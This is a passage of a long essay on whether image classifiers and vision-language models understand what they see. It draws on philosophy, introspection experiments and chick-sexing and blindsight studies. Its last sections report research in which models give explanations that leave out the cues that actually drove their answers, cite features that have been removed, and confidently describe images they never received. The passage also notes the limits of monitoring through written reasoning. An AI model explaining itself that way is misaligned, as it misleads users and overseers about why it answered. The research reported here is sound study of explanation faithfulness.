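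Buckner sees an answer to Hume in this leftover information. If a network can go from a particular chair to the general category, a related network might go from the category to particular chairs. Researchers have built networks that generate new, plausible chairs seen from different angles. Recognising chairs was once a famous obstacle, and in the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that no program could find arbitrary chairs in arbitrary photographs. By 2018, when Buckner wrote, various convolutional networks could label chairs in a standard set of cluttered scenes with 50–70% accuracy.

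Edmund Husserl pressed the old objection that empiricist abstraction is circular. Any two things are alike in some respect, so we can form the idea of a triangle from similar figures only if we already attend to their triangular shape. A classifier avoids this circularity only because its training labels determine which pictures to treat alike. Buckner's account therefore explains how a network learns a category more convincingly than it explains where categories come from.

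Buckner's claim is limited. He credits networks with "conceptualizations", an individual's way of grouping things, but not with the concepts that interest Brandom, which answer to shared standards of correctness. He also treats abstraction as only one component of intelligence. His later book, *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, goes further. According to the commentary *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), one of the book's two main claims is that suitably built and trained networks can explain a wide range of human and animal mental faculties.

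### Real but fractured understanding

Freeborn is more willing than Tamir and Shech to say that networks understand, and sets conditions for what he calls systematic understanding. A system understands some property of a target, such as whether the animal in front of a camera is a cat, to the extent that:

1. The system contains a part that works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
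2. This model tracks the property without memorising it.
3. Stable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, connect the model with the target.
4. The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

In a cat classifier, the model is the arrangement of images in the hidden layers. The bridge principles include the camera, which turns light into pixels, and the list that matches the network's outputs to labels. They count only if they run automatically as part of the system, so any understanding belongs to the camera, network and label list together. If a researcher extracts something from the hidden layers that the system itself never uses, it doesn't count toward the system's understanding.

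Partial understanding does not require words or reasons. Freeborn gives the example of a child who can sort unfamiliar pets into cats and dogs without being able to say how. He also uses the history of astronomy to show that understanding comes in degrees. Tycho Brahe could predict where Mars would be by filling in gaps between his observations. Johannes Kepler understood more, because he could derive the planet's positions from an ellipse, and Isaac Newton understood more still, because he could derive the ellipse from a law of gravity.

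The second condition best separates understanding from mere success. One test is to change things that shouldn't matter, such as the background or the lighting, and see whether the answer stays the same. Another uses the idea that a real pattern lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing it. Suppose a friend has 1,000 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and you want to send the labels. Listing the labels takes 1,000 bits. If a 300-bit rule gets all but 20 right, and correcting each mistake takes about 10 bits, the total is about 500. If you had assigned the labels by tossing a coin, you almost certainly couldn't find a rule that saved this much.

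Most large classifiers would fail this test if it were applied literally. Listing ImageNet's million or so training labels takes a little over 10 million bits, at about 10 bits per label, while a network with 25 million weights stored at 16 bits each takes 400 million bits. Freeborn therefore uses a network's effective length, and asks whether it grows in step with the number of training examples, as a lookup table's would. This is sensible, but the result will depend on how one describes the network.

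Freeborn thinks that networks often meet his conditions but that their understanding is typically fractured. A classifier might recognise cats close up by their faces and distant cats by their outlines, with little connection between the two methods. We would then learn almost nothing about one method from better evidence about the other. Freeborn borrows a term from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a theory "monstrous" if its parts do not support each other in this way. The network's internal quantities may also not correspond to ears, whiskers or anything else we have a word for, and the same units may mix several such features. Small changes to a picture can then move it from a range of inputs that the network handles well to one that it handles badly.

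Training makes such patchworks likely. It rewards a low loss however the network achieves it, and a collection of local rules is often easier to reach than one general rule. Once the loss is low, training does little to reorganise these rules. The hypothesis would explain the two contradictory reactions to networks that Freeborn noted. Freeborn doesn't think such patchworks are unique to networks. A physicist who catches a ball doesn't solve Newton's equations, and would probably miss it on the Moon, but still understands something about how balls move.

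### Stand-ins for concepts

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, accepts that networks develop what he calls functional concept proxies, which play the same causal role as concepts in some tasks but not in others. He doubts that having these proxies amounts to having concepts.

Boge reaches this verdict with a less demanding notion of a concept than Brandom's, one that allows animals to have concepts. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp imagines a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, but always treats a third dog as a threat. The best explanation seems to be that the first dog can combine its representation of each dog with separate representations of partners and threats. On this notion, concepts are fairly stable but open to revision, and they get their content partly from their links with other meaningful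 representations.

Boge argues that networks probably lack the right links and have some wrong ones. One of his examples is a network that generated pictures of rooms and landscapes. Bau and colleagues found units in it that were associated with trees, and switching them off removed trees from the pictures, much as a person who lost the concept of a tree might lose the ability to draw one. But other units produced greyish-violet smudges, which the network added to bedrooms along with beds. A person who knows what a bed is would be unlikely to mistake smudges for furniture. Boge concludes that the network had learned which patterns of pixels go together. The example gives his argument some support, but a few bad units are weak evidence about the good ones, and the network was built to produce pictures, not to classify them.

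An example from particle physics shows how useful a proxy can be. Chang and colleagues trained a network to pick out simulated collisions that produced a new particle. They never gave it the particle's mass, which physicists have to calculate from other measurements. When they adjusted the data to remove the information about mass, the network did no better than guessing in one of their two test cases. It had evidently relied on a proxy for the concept of mass, yet it did not understand that particles exist, or that they scatter and decay.

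For Boge, this creates the reverse of the problem with Clever Hans, the horse that was only watching his questioner. Engineers use the horse's name for networks that succeed by using a cue that won't work elsewhere. In what Boge calls the Actually Smart Hans Problem, the network has learned a feature that works across the data, but no human has noticed it or has a concept for it. We would then have excellent predictions without understanding why they come true.

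Looking inside the network may not help much. Iten and colleagues trained a network to predict the motion of a pendulum and found that two of its internal units matched the quantities physicists use for the restoring force and the damping. They could see this because they already knew what to plot the units against. For an unknown feature, we would have nothing to compare them with. Boge thinks the problem is worse because the network has only proxies for concepts. We could perhaps learn the new concept from a machine with real concepts, but he warns that the reasons we get from a machine without them might be nonsense even when its predictions are right.

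It would also be hard at first to tell a network that uses a real feature from one that uses an accidental cue, because both give correct answers and nobody knows why. Testing them on data gathered in a different way would help, since a cue that depends on one camera or hospital should stop working. If a network still gave correct answers, that would show that the feature is real, but we still wouldn't know what it is.

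### Does any good curve fit count as understanding?

All of these accounts face the same objection. Everything a network has learned is contained in a function fitted to data. If fitting data well were enough for understanding, a straight line fitted to people's heights and weights would understand how the two are related, which seems absurd.

Tamir and Shech can reply that they never infer understanding from a good fit alone. The heat sensor at the gate might work perfectly well if only cats and mice came by, but it has almost no internal representation to examine. A straight line would score just as badly on the second and third signs. Tamir and Shech can also accept that the line gets a tiny score, because their signs measure how close a system comes to understanding, with no threshold it must reach.

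Buckner answers that how a network fits a curve matters more than whether it can. Even a network with a single hidden layer can provably approximate any continuous function if the layer is large enough, so the ability to fit curves does little to distinguish one network from another. A deep convolutional network can reach a good solution in practice because it reuses the same detectors across the image and simplifies the image step by step. Buckner cites a calculation that convolution finds edges about 60,000 times more efficiently than an older type of network would. The objection therefore describes what all networks have in common and leaves out the abstraction that only some perform. But efficiency alone can't produce understanding, since a fast calculator doesn't understand arithmetic better than a slow one.

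Freeborn trained a small network on 60% of the possible pairs in a task that required it to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 110 + 5 gives 2. The network soon got nearly all of the training pairs right but kept failing on the rest until much later in training, when its accuracy on them suddenly rose to almost 100%. Its fit to the training data was nearly perfect both before and after this change, but only the later network had a model that followed the rule for addition, and only it counts as understanding by Freeborn's conditions. He also rejects the idea that a function made of flat pieces must be too crude to capture a smooth or complicated reality, since scientists constantly use models whose mathematics differs from that of the thing they describe.

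This shows that fitting existing data is not enough, but it doesn't exclude simple systems that also predict new data. A spreadsheet that used the line for height and weight to make predictions would seem to meet Freeborn's conditions to a small degree. He could accept this, since he says his notion is deliberately thin, but readers who want "understanding" to mark out something special will find it too thin.

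Boge accepts even more of the objection. When a reviewer asked whether a statistical formula with a term for social status has a proxy for that concept, he answered "presumably yes", and he said the same about an automatic door with an electric eye and the concept of a person. He can concede this because having a proxy is not the same as understanding. For Boge, deep networks are special because they develop proxies themselves, whereas an engineer put the electric eye in the door. But this distinction is about how the proxies arose. If someone copied a trained network's weights by hand into a new machine, the copy would do everything the original did. Brandom's view that learning is irrelevant to whether something has concepts seems right here, even if one disagrees with him about what is relevant.

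### One cat flap, several verdicts

The differences between these accounts are easiest to see in an example. A hypothetical cat flap has a camera and a classifier that has learned to open it only for cats. The classifier recognises cats it has never seen, by day and by night, and keeps the flap shut for small dogs. With a little retraining, it can also recognise foxes. But in its first winter, it shuts out a cat with snow on its back.

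Tamir and Shech would say that the flap shows clear signs of understanding how to identify cats, many more than a heat sensor would, but they would not say that it understands. The snowy cat lowers the flap's score for performance and might show that its layers are sensitive to something irrelevant.

Freeborn would say that the flap understands within limits, because it has a working model of which visitors are cats. The model fails in snow, just as the physicist's skill with a ball would fail on the Moon. Buckner could agree that the flap has abstracted a category from its training photographs, since his account requires more tolerance of nuisance variation than other systems have, but not perfect tolerance.

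Boge would take the flap's failure in snow as a possible sign that it never had the concept of a cat, even when it was getting everything right. He and Freeborn disagree about this. One failure shouldn't settle the question, because people also mistake things in bad weather. Boge needs a failure that would be bizarre in someone who knew what a cat was. Anyone could misidentify a cat half buried in snow. If a few flakes made the flap identify the cat as a teapot, Boge's explanation would be more plausible, though Freeborn could still say the flap had a badly fractured understanding.

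Suppose instead that the flap never fails, even in snow, and that researchers discover it relies on a regularity in fur that no zoologist has described. Freeborn would count this as understanding in terms that don't match ours. Tamir and Shech would have to count the regularity as relevant information, since it identifies cats. Boge could still say that the flap had only a proxy if it failed at other tasks that need the concept of a cat, but zoologists would also have lacked a concept of the regularity.

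## People who recognise things without being able to say how

Those who credit a classifier with a little understanding do not require it to give reasons, and they can point out that people often cannot give them either. Most adults can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but have no idea how they do it. If being unable to explain this showed a lack of understanding, people would understand far less of what they see than we normally suppose. How well the comparison supports the case for classifiers depends on exactly what people are unable to explain.

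### Wrong about our own choices

The best-known evidence that people misreport the causes of their choices comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). Under the guise of a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly whether position had mattered, almost everyone denied it.

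In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word association task. Nisbett and Wilson expected that learning "ocean–moon" would make students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the eight cues they tested doubled the rate of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. At those rates, about half of the expected answers would have come up without any cue, so some of these explanations may well have been right, though we can't tell which from the experiment.

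Nisbett and Wilson's theory is that people explain a judgement by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an outsider would, rather than by observing how they reached it. Another of their experiments supports this quite well. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Cutting a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to it. Students who had read the shorter version predicted almost the same effect. On this theory, people explain themselves correctly when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, and the position of a pair of stockings is not a plausible cause.

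*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking experiment tests the wrong thing. Introspection should be judged by whether it reveals the shoppers' decision process, and position was a cause of that process rather than part of it. For example, a shopper might correctly report comparing the pairs by touch without knowing that position had biased the comparison. The experiment also shows a bias only across the whole group, so any particular shopper might have picked the right-hand pair for the reason given.

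In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time, and at most 26% including those they identified afterwards.

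Most people explained the choice they hadn't made. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the explanations of real choices. Some cited a feature that only the rejected face had, so it can't have been why they chose the other one. A few gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a switch. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) reports similar results with jam and tea. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, people noticed no more than half of the switches.

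People describe their own decisions more accurately in some conditions. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices, each between two homes that differed in nine ways, such as size and nearby traffic, and then say how much each attribute had mattered. In two such studies, the average correlation between these reports and the weights that best fitted a person's actual choices was 0.80 and 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match. For choices between films, it was 0.57. Observers who saw the same choices, and earned a bonus for accuracy, were worse at describing how the chooser had decided. So the choosers seem to have had some direct knowledge of how they decided, and were not just applying general theories about how people choose.

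But the participants had a list of nine attributes in front of them, and the researchers had told them to pay attention to how they chose. People recognise a cat without any such list or instruction. Nisbett and Wilson treated perception as the easy case for their view, and thought it would be absurd to ask people how far they relied on converging parallel lines when judging depth. People may have a fair idea of why they preferred one house to another, but they have almost no idea how they recognised a cat.

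### Chick sexers and a one-minute lesson

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, made this kind of ignorance central to his account of knowledge. "We can know more than we can tell", he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). We can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually can't say how. A witness can convey much about a face by choosing from police pictures of noses and mouths, but Polanyi argued that the witness knew the face before seeing the pictures and still can't say how they match the nose they remember to one of them. His claim therefore holds even when people can put some of what they know into words, because using those words takes a further skill that they haven't described.

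A common example is the sorting of day-old chicks by sex. Hatcheries that supply egg producers want to remove the males before spending money on feed, but a cockerel's comb appears only after about a month. Professional sexers look at a chick's genital opening for around half a second and can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. According to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), sexers claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide, and just see that the chick is male or female.

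The psychologist Irving Biederman had looked on and off for almost twenty years at pictures of the parts that distinguish male chicks from females, without finding the difference. He and Shiffrar finally asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the important spot in each picture (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987, *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*). Carlson circled the "bead", a bump about the size of a pinhead. The researchers noticed that it bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females, and Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch.

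They then turned this into an instruction sheet that took about a minute to read. Readers had to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look at the swelling between or just above their ends. A male's would be round, like a ball or a watermelon, and a female's would be flattish or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. Novices sorted 18 pictures, half of them male, then sorted them again in a different order. Only some of them read the sheet in between. Five professionals also sorted the pictures.

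| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | |

The novices had not become better sexers than the professionals. The pictures came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types, and the professionals had never worked from pictures. With a live chick, they could change the pressure of their fingers to bring out the shape of the bead. Weighting the pictures by how common each type is raises the instructed novices' score to 89.8% and the professionals' to 84.1%, which is still well below what the professionals achieve at work. The novices also hadn't learned to handle a chick. The sexers estimated that they themselves had taken two to six years to reach their best performance, largely because of the rare types.

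The pattern of mistakes is better evidence than the scores. The correlation between the pictures that novices got right and those that professionals got right was only 0.21 before the lesson, but 0.82 afterwards. The simplest explanation is that both groups were now relying mostly on the shape of the bead.

This makes chick sexing a weaker example of wordless knowledge than its reputation suggests. Some of the sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but none remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. They had learned by sorting live chicks while experts checked their answers, much as a classifier learns from labelled photographs. They became highly skilled without being given a rule, though a fairly simple one turned out to cover much of what they did. Other people may therefore be able to explain a skill that an expert can't.

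### Blindsight

The chick sexer knows that the chick is male but may not know how they know. Some people with brain damage can't even say what is in front of them, yet respond to it correctly. *Blindsight revisited* (Weiskrantz, 1996) describes patients with damage to the primary visual cortex, the main entry point for visual information into the brain's outer layer. They report being blind in part of their field of view. But when researchers present something there and make them choose between two answers, some of these patients choose correctly far more often than chance would predict, even though they say they are "just guessing".

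One of them, known as GY, had injured his head in a road accident at age eight. He could trace the path of a moving target with his hand throughout his blind area. In another test, he used two keys to report which way a spot moved and two more to report whether he had experienced anything, however slight. When the spot moved slowly, he reported no experience but still did well at identifying its direction.

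Only a minority of patients with this kind of damage show the ability, and researchers disagree about whether it is really unconscious vision. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, reproduced the usual results with a patient called GR, but a further experiment suggested that GR had very poor conscious vision rather than none. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* reports that blindsight seems to disappear in studies that let patients choose from a graded scale, with options such as "weak experience", instead of answering yes or no. But Derrien, Garric and colleagues (2022), in *The nature of blindsight*, cite evidence that patients deny awareness in the blind area even when they perform equally well in both halves of their visual field.

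If the traditional interpretation is right, blindsight is the closest human parallel to a plain classifier. Both give reliable answers when forced to choose from a list, as softmax forces a classifier to do, but neither gives anything beyond the answer. Few people would say that GY understood what was in his blind area, so the parallel doesn't support the claim that classifiers understand what they see. *Evaluative experiences* uses blindsight to challenge the view that a reliable process is enough to justify a belief, because the patient's guess may be reliable even though nothing supports it from the patient's own point of view.

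GY also had trouble using the information. *Blindsight is unlike normal conscious vision* (2008) describes an experiment in which a striped pattern appeared either high or low and GY had to report the opposite position. He could do this in his normal field. In the blind area he tended to give the pattern's real position, and did so more often as its contrast increased. Derrien and colleagues describe his performance on such a task as no better than chance, but on either account he couldn't follow the instructions. Blindsight can still have some practical use. *Unconscious knowledge* points to patients who may be able to grasp objects they deny seeing, or walk round obstacles unprompted.

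### What an expert without words lacks

Philosophers often discuss a child whose parent says that the house burned down because of faulty wiring. The child now knows why the house burned down and can repeat the explanation, but has no idea how wiring could start a fire. The philosopher Alison Hills argues that understanding why something is so requires being able to work with explanations, not just knowing the right one. Someone who understands why p is true, where q is the reason, can do six things to some extent.

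Hills's account is about why things are so, and the shape of a bead doesn't make a chick male. The account can still be adapted to recognition if p is that this chick belongs with the males and q is that its bead is round, which is the evidence for p. Imagine a sexer who is as accurate as Carlson but can say only "male" or "female".

| Ability | The sexer without words |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why p | Probably has it, as Carlson accepted the sketch |
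| Explain why p in one's own words | Lacks it |
| Conclude p from q | Has it on seeing the bead, perhaps not on hearing it described |
| Draw a similar conclusion in a similar case | Has it, in the same way |
| Given p, pick out q as the reason | Lacks it |
| Do the same in a similar case | Lacks it |

The sexer lacks the abilities that involve producing an explanation but has at least a practical version of the others. The child has the opposite problem. It seems right to say that neither fully understands why. But the sexer's gap is narrow, and a minute with the instruction sheet would close much of it.

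A plain classifier trained on the same pictures would have even less understanding, because it can't follow an explanation. It might well infer "male" from the shape of the bead, even in new cases, and those who think of understanding as a skill will count this in its favour. Sullivan, however, argues in *Understanding* that although abilities such as constructing explanations and drawing conclusions are part of understanding why, they are the cognitive abilities found in ordinary knowledge of facts, not the practical abilities of someone who knows how to do something. If she is right, being very good at sorting chicks isn't even a partial understanding of why a chick belongs in one tray and not the other.

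### Causes and reasons

People's judgements can have causes that don't support them, just as a sofa can raise a network's score for "cat". Someone who asks "Why did you say it was a cat?" may therefore want to know either what caused the judgement or what reason there is for it. Other people may know the cause better than the speaker does, as Nisbett and Wilson knew that the position of the stockings had influenced shoppers' choices. We check a reason, such as "it has whiskers and pointed ears", by looking at the animal. If it has them, the reason is a good one, even if the speaker's visual system actually used the animal's outline.

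When people explain a choice, they may or may not identify what caused it, and they may or may not give a good reason for it. A shopper who said "because it was on the right" would have identified the cause but given no reason to think the stockings were better. A student who named Tide because they had memorised "ocean" could still give a sensible reason by saying "Tide is the best-known detergent". A shopper who said the right-hand stockings were better made would have been wrong about both the cause and the quality, since all the pairs were the same. A novice who has read the instruction sheet and says "because the bead is round" is probably giving both the actual cause and a good reason.

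The experiments on stockings and word pairs show that people often misreport the causes of their own responses. Brandom asked for reasons rather than causes, so the experiments don't refute him. Someone can know what follows from calling a thing red, and what would count against it, without knowing anything about the retina.

Choice blindness is more troubling for his view, because people gave fluent reasons for a choice they had never made. If reasons come so easily afterwards, perhaps they rarely have anything to do with the judgement. *People confabulate with high confidence* (2021) connects such confabulation with decisions that have weak internal support, and a quick preference between two strangers' faces may be one of those. The participants also had no right answer to check their reasons against, whereas recognition usually has one. If a colleague says that the bead looks flat, the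 sexer who called it round can look again and may change the verdict. The reason then matters even if it played no part in the original judgement.

### Does the classifier's silence prove nothing?

Defenders of classifiers can argue that people understand what they see without being able to explain how they recognise it, so a classifier that can't explain how it recognises cats may still understand them.

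This argument is good as far as it goes. It defeats the claim that all understanding requires being able to explain one's own processing, a standard that nobody recognising a friend could meet. It is a separate question whether demanding explanations from machines but not from people is a double standard, and that has more to do with when to rely on machines.

People who can't say how they recognise cats can still say other things about cats. Similarly, a chick sexer who can't describe the bead still knows that a male chick will grow into a cockerel and never lay an egg. The experiments on introspection don't cast doubt on this knowledge, because it doesn't come from introspection. The argument overlooks it when people use it, as they often do, to conclude that a classifier's inability to explain its decisions is irrelevant and that its recognition is on a par with ours.

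People can also correct themselves. When the sexers doubted their sorting of a tray, they sorted the whole batch again. They showed an ambiguous chick to colleagues, and if the colleagues disagreed, they cut it open to check its sex. The novices improved by more than twenty percentage points after reading one page, with no new labelled examples. A plain classifier can't read the page, so to get the same improvement, engineers would have to change its weights, normally by training it on more labelled pictures.

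People can also use what they recognise for many purposes. Someone who sees a cat on the lawn can bring the rabbit indoors, warn a guest with an allergy, or say "dog" because the rules of a game require the opposite answer. GY couldn't deliberately give the opposite answer for things shown in his blind area, which suggests that even a human brain can respond correctly to something without making it available for every purpose. Much of this flexibility doesn't need words. A person who can no longer speak after a stroke may still put out milk for the cat but not for the china ornament beside it.

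None of this proves that a plain classifier understands nothing. On an account like Freeborn's, it may still have a working model of which pictures show cats. But any argument for that must be based on what the network does and how it does it, not on the gaps in human self-knowledge.

A defender might reply that the comparison is unfair, since the visual part of a human brain can't say what a cat is either, and only passes its results to other parts that can. This is reasonable, and it suggests comparing a classifier with a visual cortex instead of a whole person. That comparison is more favourable to the classifier's abilities, but it gives little support to the claim that the classifier understands, because we normally say that a person understands cats, not that their visual cortex does.

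## Image models that explain themselves in words

People recognise a cat with the visual cortex but need other parts of the brain to say what a cat is. Vision-language models have a similar division of labour, in which one network processes the picture and another processes the words. If a user asks why a photograph shows a cat, the model may produce the answer that the animal has pointed ears and whiskers. It can also produce inferences that the parrot and the plain classifier could not, such as that a cat is a mammal and can't be a dog.

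Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's theory suits language models because it doesn't explain meaning by how words represent the world. Their argument is harder to apply when a model explains its decision about a photograph, because the model could reason fluently about cats in general and still choose its reasons without regard to the cat in the picture.

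### How the picture reaches the words

In a typical design, a vision transformer turns each patch of the picture into a list of numbers, and a small connecting network converts these lists into the format that a language model uses for words. The language model receives the patches and the question as one sequence. It writes its reply a word or part of a word at a time, adding each one to the sequence before computing the next. It chooses each one much as a classifier chooses a label, by scoring every item in its vocabulary.

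When the user asks "Why do you say that is a cat?", the answer "cat" is already in the sequence the model is continuing. Training favours plausible continuations, and "because it has whiskers" is plausible after "cat" whatever the picture shows. The model would give the same explanation whether it had used the whiskers in the photograph or only what people usually write about cats.

Asking for the reasoning before the answer doesn't remove the problem. *Journey Before Destination* points out that features inside the model can lead to the answer without passing through the written reasoning. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) tracked the confidence of 18 models as they reasoned and found that the reasoning tended to reinforce the answer each model had favoured early on.

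Some models can also zoom in on part of the picture while they reason. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) took two such models and replaced each close-up with a different part of the same picture. Accuracy hardly changed, but it fell a lot when they put mistakes into the written reasoning, so the words influenced the answers much more than the close-ups did. They blame training that rewarded the models for zooming in, whether or not the close-up showed anything useful. The models still had the whole picture, though, and may have found what they needed there.

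### Do models follow the rules they state?

Nemitz and colleagues asked both models and people how much of an apple must be red before it counts as red. Their roughly 20,000 drawings show 220 objects, in their usual colours or in odd ones (a blue strawberry, for example), and 25 simple shapes, such as a pentagon, that have no usual colour. The team tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Each of 173 people judged 90 drawings and set their own threshold on a slider, either beforehand or afterwards.

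People didn't follow their own rules exactly either. Those who set the threshold first chose 60% on average, but they began calling things coloured at about 33%. Those who set it last chose 52% but began at 26%. With half-coloured drawings, people followed their stated rule only about 30% of the time. Nemitz and colleagues think people were trying to follow their rules but overestimated how much colour they saw, as people had in earlier experiments. Those experiments found errors of 10–20%, too small to make 33% look like 60%, so overestimation probably explains only part of the gap.

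The difference between objects and shapes is better evidence. People treated apples, blue strawberries and pentagons alike. The models followed their rules less well for objects in their usual colours than for shapes, even when the researchers compared drawings with similar amounts of colour. The gap was 5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and between 25 and 32 for the other four. Those four also named a colour for 15–25% of the objects that had no colour, which Opus 4.6 and the people never did.

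Poor perception doesn't explain this. GPT-5-mini estimated the coloured share of the drawings quite accurately when asked directly, so it had the number it needed to apply its rule. The rules also changed with the picture. Qwen3.5-9B put the threshold at 30% when shown an uncoloured object and at over 60% when shown a fully coloured one, which suggests that it produced a new rule for each drawing. GPT-5's thresholds changed much less.

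### Editing the picture to test the reason

Most explanations cite something in one particular picture rather than a general rule like the one about apples. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) devised a way to check such explanations in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*. They ask the model a question about a picture and then ask for its reasons. A language model lists the visual features cited in the explanation, and an image editor changes one of them and leaves the rest of the picture alone. They then repeat the question, and a language model judges whether the new answer and explanation fit the edited picture.

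The original version of the test required the output to change whenever the editor altered a feature that the model's explanation had cited as decisive. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, relaxed this rule so that an unchanged answer passes if other features still support it and the explanation no longer cites features that are gone. They also added an automatic check that the edit hasn't changed the rest of the picture.

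An invented example shows how the newer scoring works. The photograph is of a cat on a sofa.

1. The researcher asks what animal is on the sofa, and the model answers "a cat". Its explanation cites pointed ears and long whiskers.
2. The editor folds the ears flat. Some cats have folded ears, so "a cat" is still correct. The model gives that answer again and now cites the whiskers and the striped coat. The answer scores 1 and so does the explanation, and 1 × 1 = 1.
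3. The editor removes the whiskers as well. The model again answers "a cat", which is still correct, but its explanation cites "long whiskers". The answer scores 1 and the explanation scores 0, and 1 × 0 = 0.
4. The model's score for this picture is the average of the two results, 0.5.

The failure in step 3 is more informative than the pass in step 2. If the model cites whiskers that aren't there, its first mention of whiskers may not have come from the picture either. But a model that answers "a cat" for anything furry on a sofa could still pass step 2, because the researchers edit only what the model cites. To detect this, someone would have to think of replacing the sofa with a lawn. Ding and colleagues accept this limit and count a pass only as a failure to find an inconsistency.

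Real models often fail. In 2026, Ding and colleagues tested six models on 300 questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial layout. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 0.60, and Gemma 3 27B scored lowest, at 0.44. Gemini had scored 0.67 in the 2025 version, which used different pictures and the stricter rule. In one example, a model recognised a racket by its strings and still cited the strings after the editor had replaced them with a solid surface. Models were generally better at adjusting their answers than their explanations.

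The scores depend somewhat on the language model that extracts the features and does the judging. Changing it lowered Gemini's score from 0.61 to 0.53 with the same image editor. But two people who checked 100 of the edits agreed with each other on 88, and the automatic verdict matched theirs on 83 of those, so judging errors can't account for most of the failures. A more serious limitation is that newer models have replaced all six.

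### Influences that explanations leave out

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation leaves out a cause of its answer by adding a cause themselves. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) took 50 pictures of coloured polygons and added marks that pointed to a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, had answered correctly for all 50 without the marks. With them, it chose the wrong answer for 44, and in 40 of those cases its reasoning didn't mention the marks. When the researchers also added a misleading written hint, the model mentioned at least one of the two cues much more often, in 43 of its 50 replies, but it was slightly less accurate, with 49 wrong answers.

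Small tests of newer models gave mixed results. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna followed the misleading cues on 19 of 22 visual comparison questions and never mentioned them, but it followed none on 48 questions about recoloured photographs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 polygon questions and mentioned them every time. The samples are too small to rank the models, but they show that newer models can still follow misleading cues without mentioning them.

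Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *A Heart Means Recursion* that a picture of a red heart could steer models towards solving simple coding problems with recursion, in which a program calls itself. The models' written accounts of such symbols differed substantially from the effect the symbols had on them.

Models also misjudge how much they depend on pictures. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, either the plot summary or the poster of a film. Each model named the film's genres and predicted what it would answer if it had both. Adding the missing item typically changed the answer for 70% of films, while the models had predicted a change for fewer than 10%. The 70% is somewhat inflated, because adding or dropping a single genre counted as a change. But the models also underestimated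 the change on a set of mathematical problems in which the picture and the text contained identical information. The typical model predicted no changes on these problems but changed 34% of its answers. Across 80 combinations of model, task and missing item, the models underestimated the change in 78, and in the other two no answers changed.

### Descriptions of pictures that nobody supplied

An explanation can even describe an image the model never received. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, sent models 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without attaching an image. On average, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models they tested confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage and distinguish it from an ordinary hallucination, in which a model gets details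 of a real input wrong.

Four models also kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy, on average, on six standard tests of visual understanding when the images were removed. The questions evidently contain many clues to the answers. To see how much these clues help, the researchers trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray test. On new questions from the same test, it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average and wrote plausible explanations of X-rays it had never received.

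GPT-5.1 did worse on three of these tests when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. They suggest that when the model proceeds as if there were an image, it exploits patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when it is openly guessing. That fits the scores, but they didn't look inside the model, and they say the idea needs testing. If they are right, researchers who screen out easy questions by asking models to guess will miss many of them.

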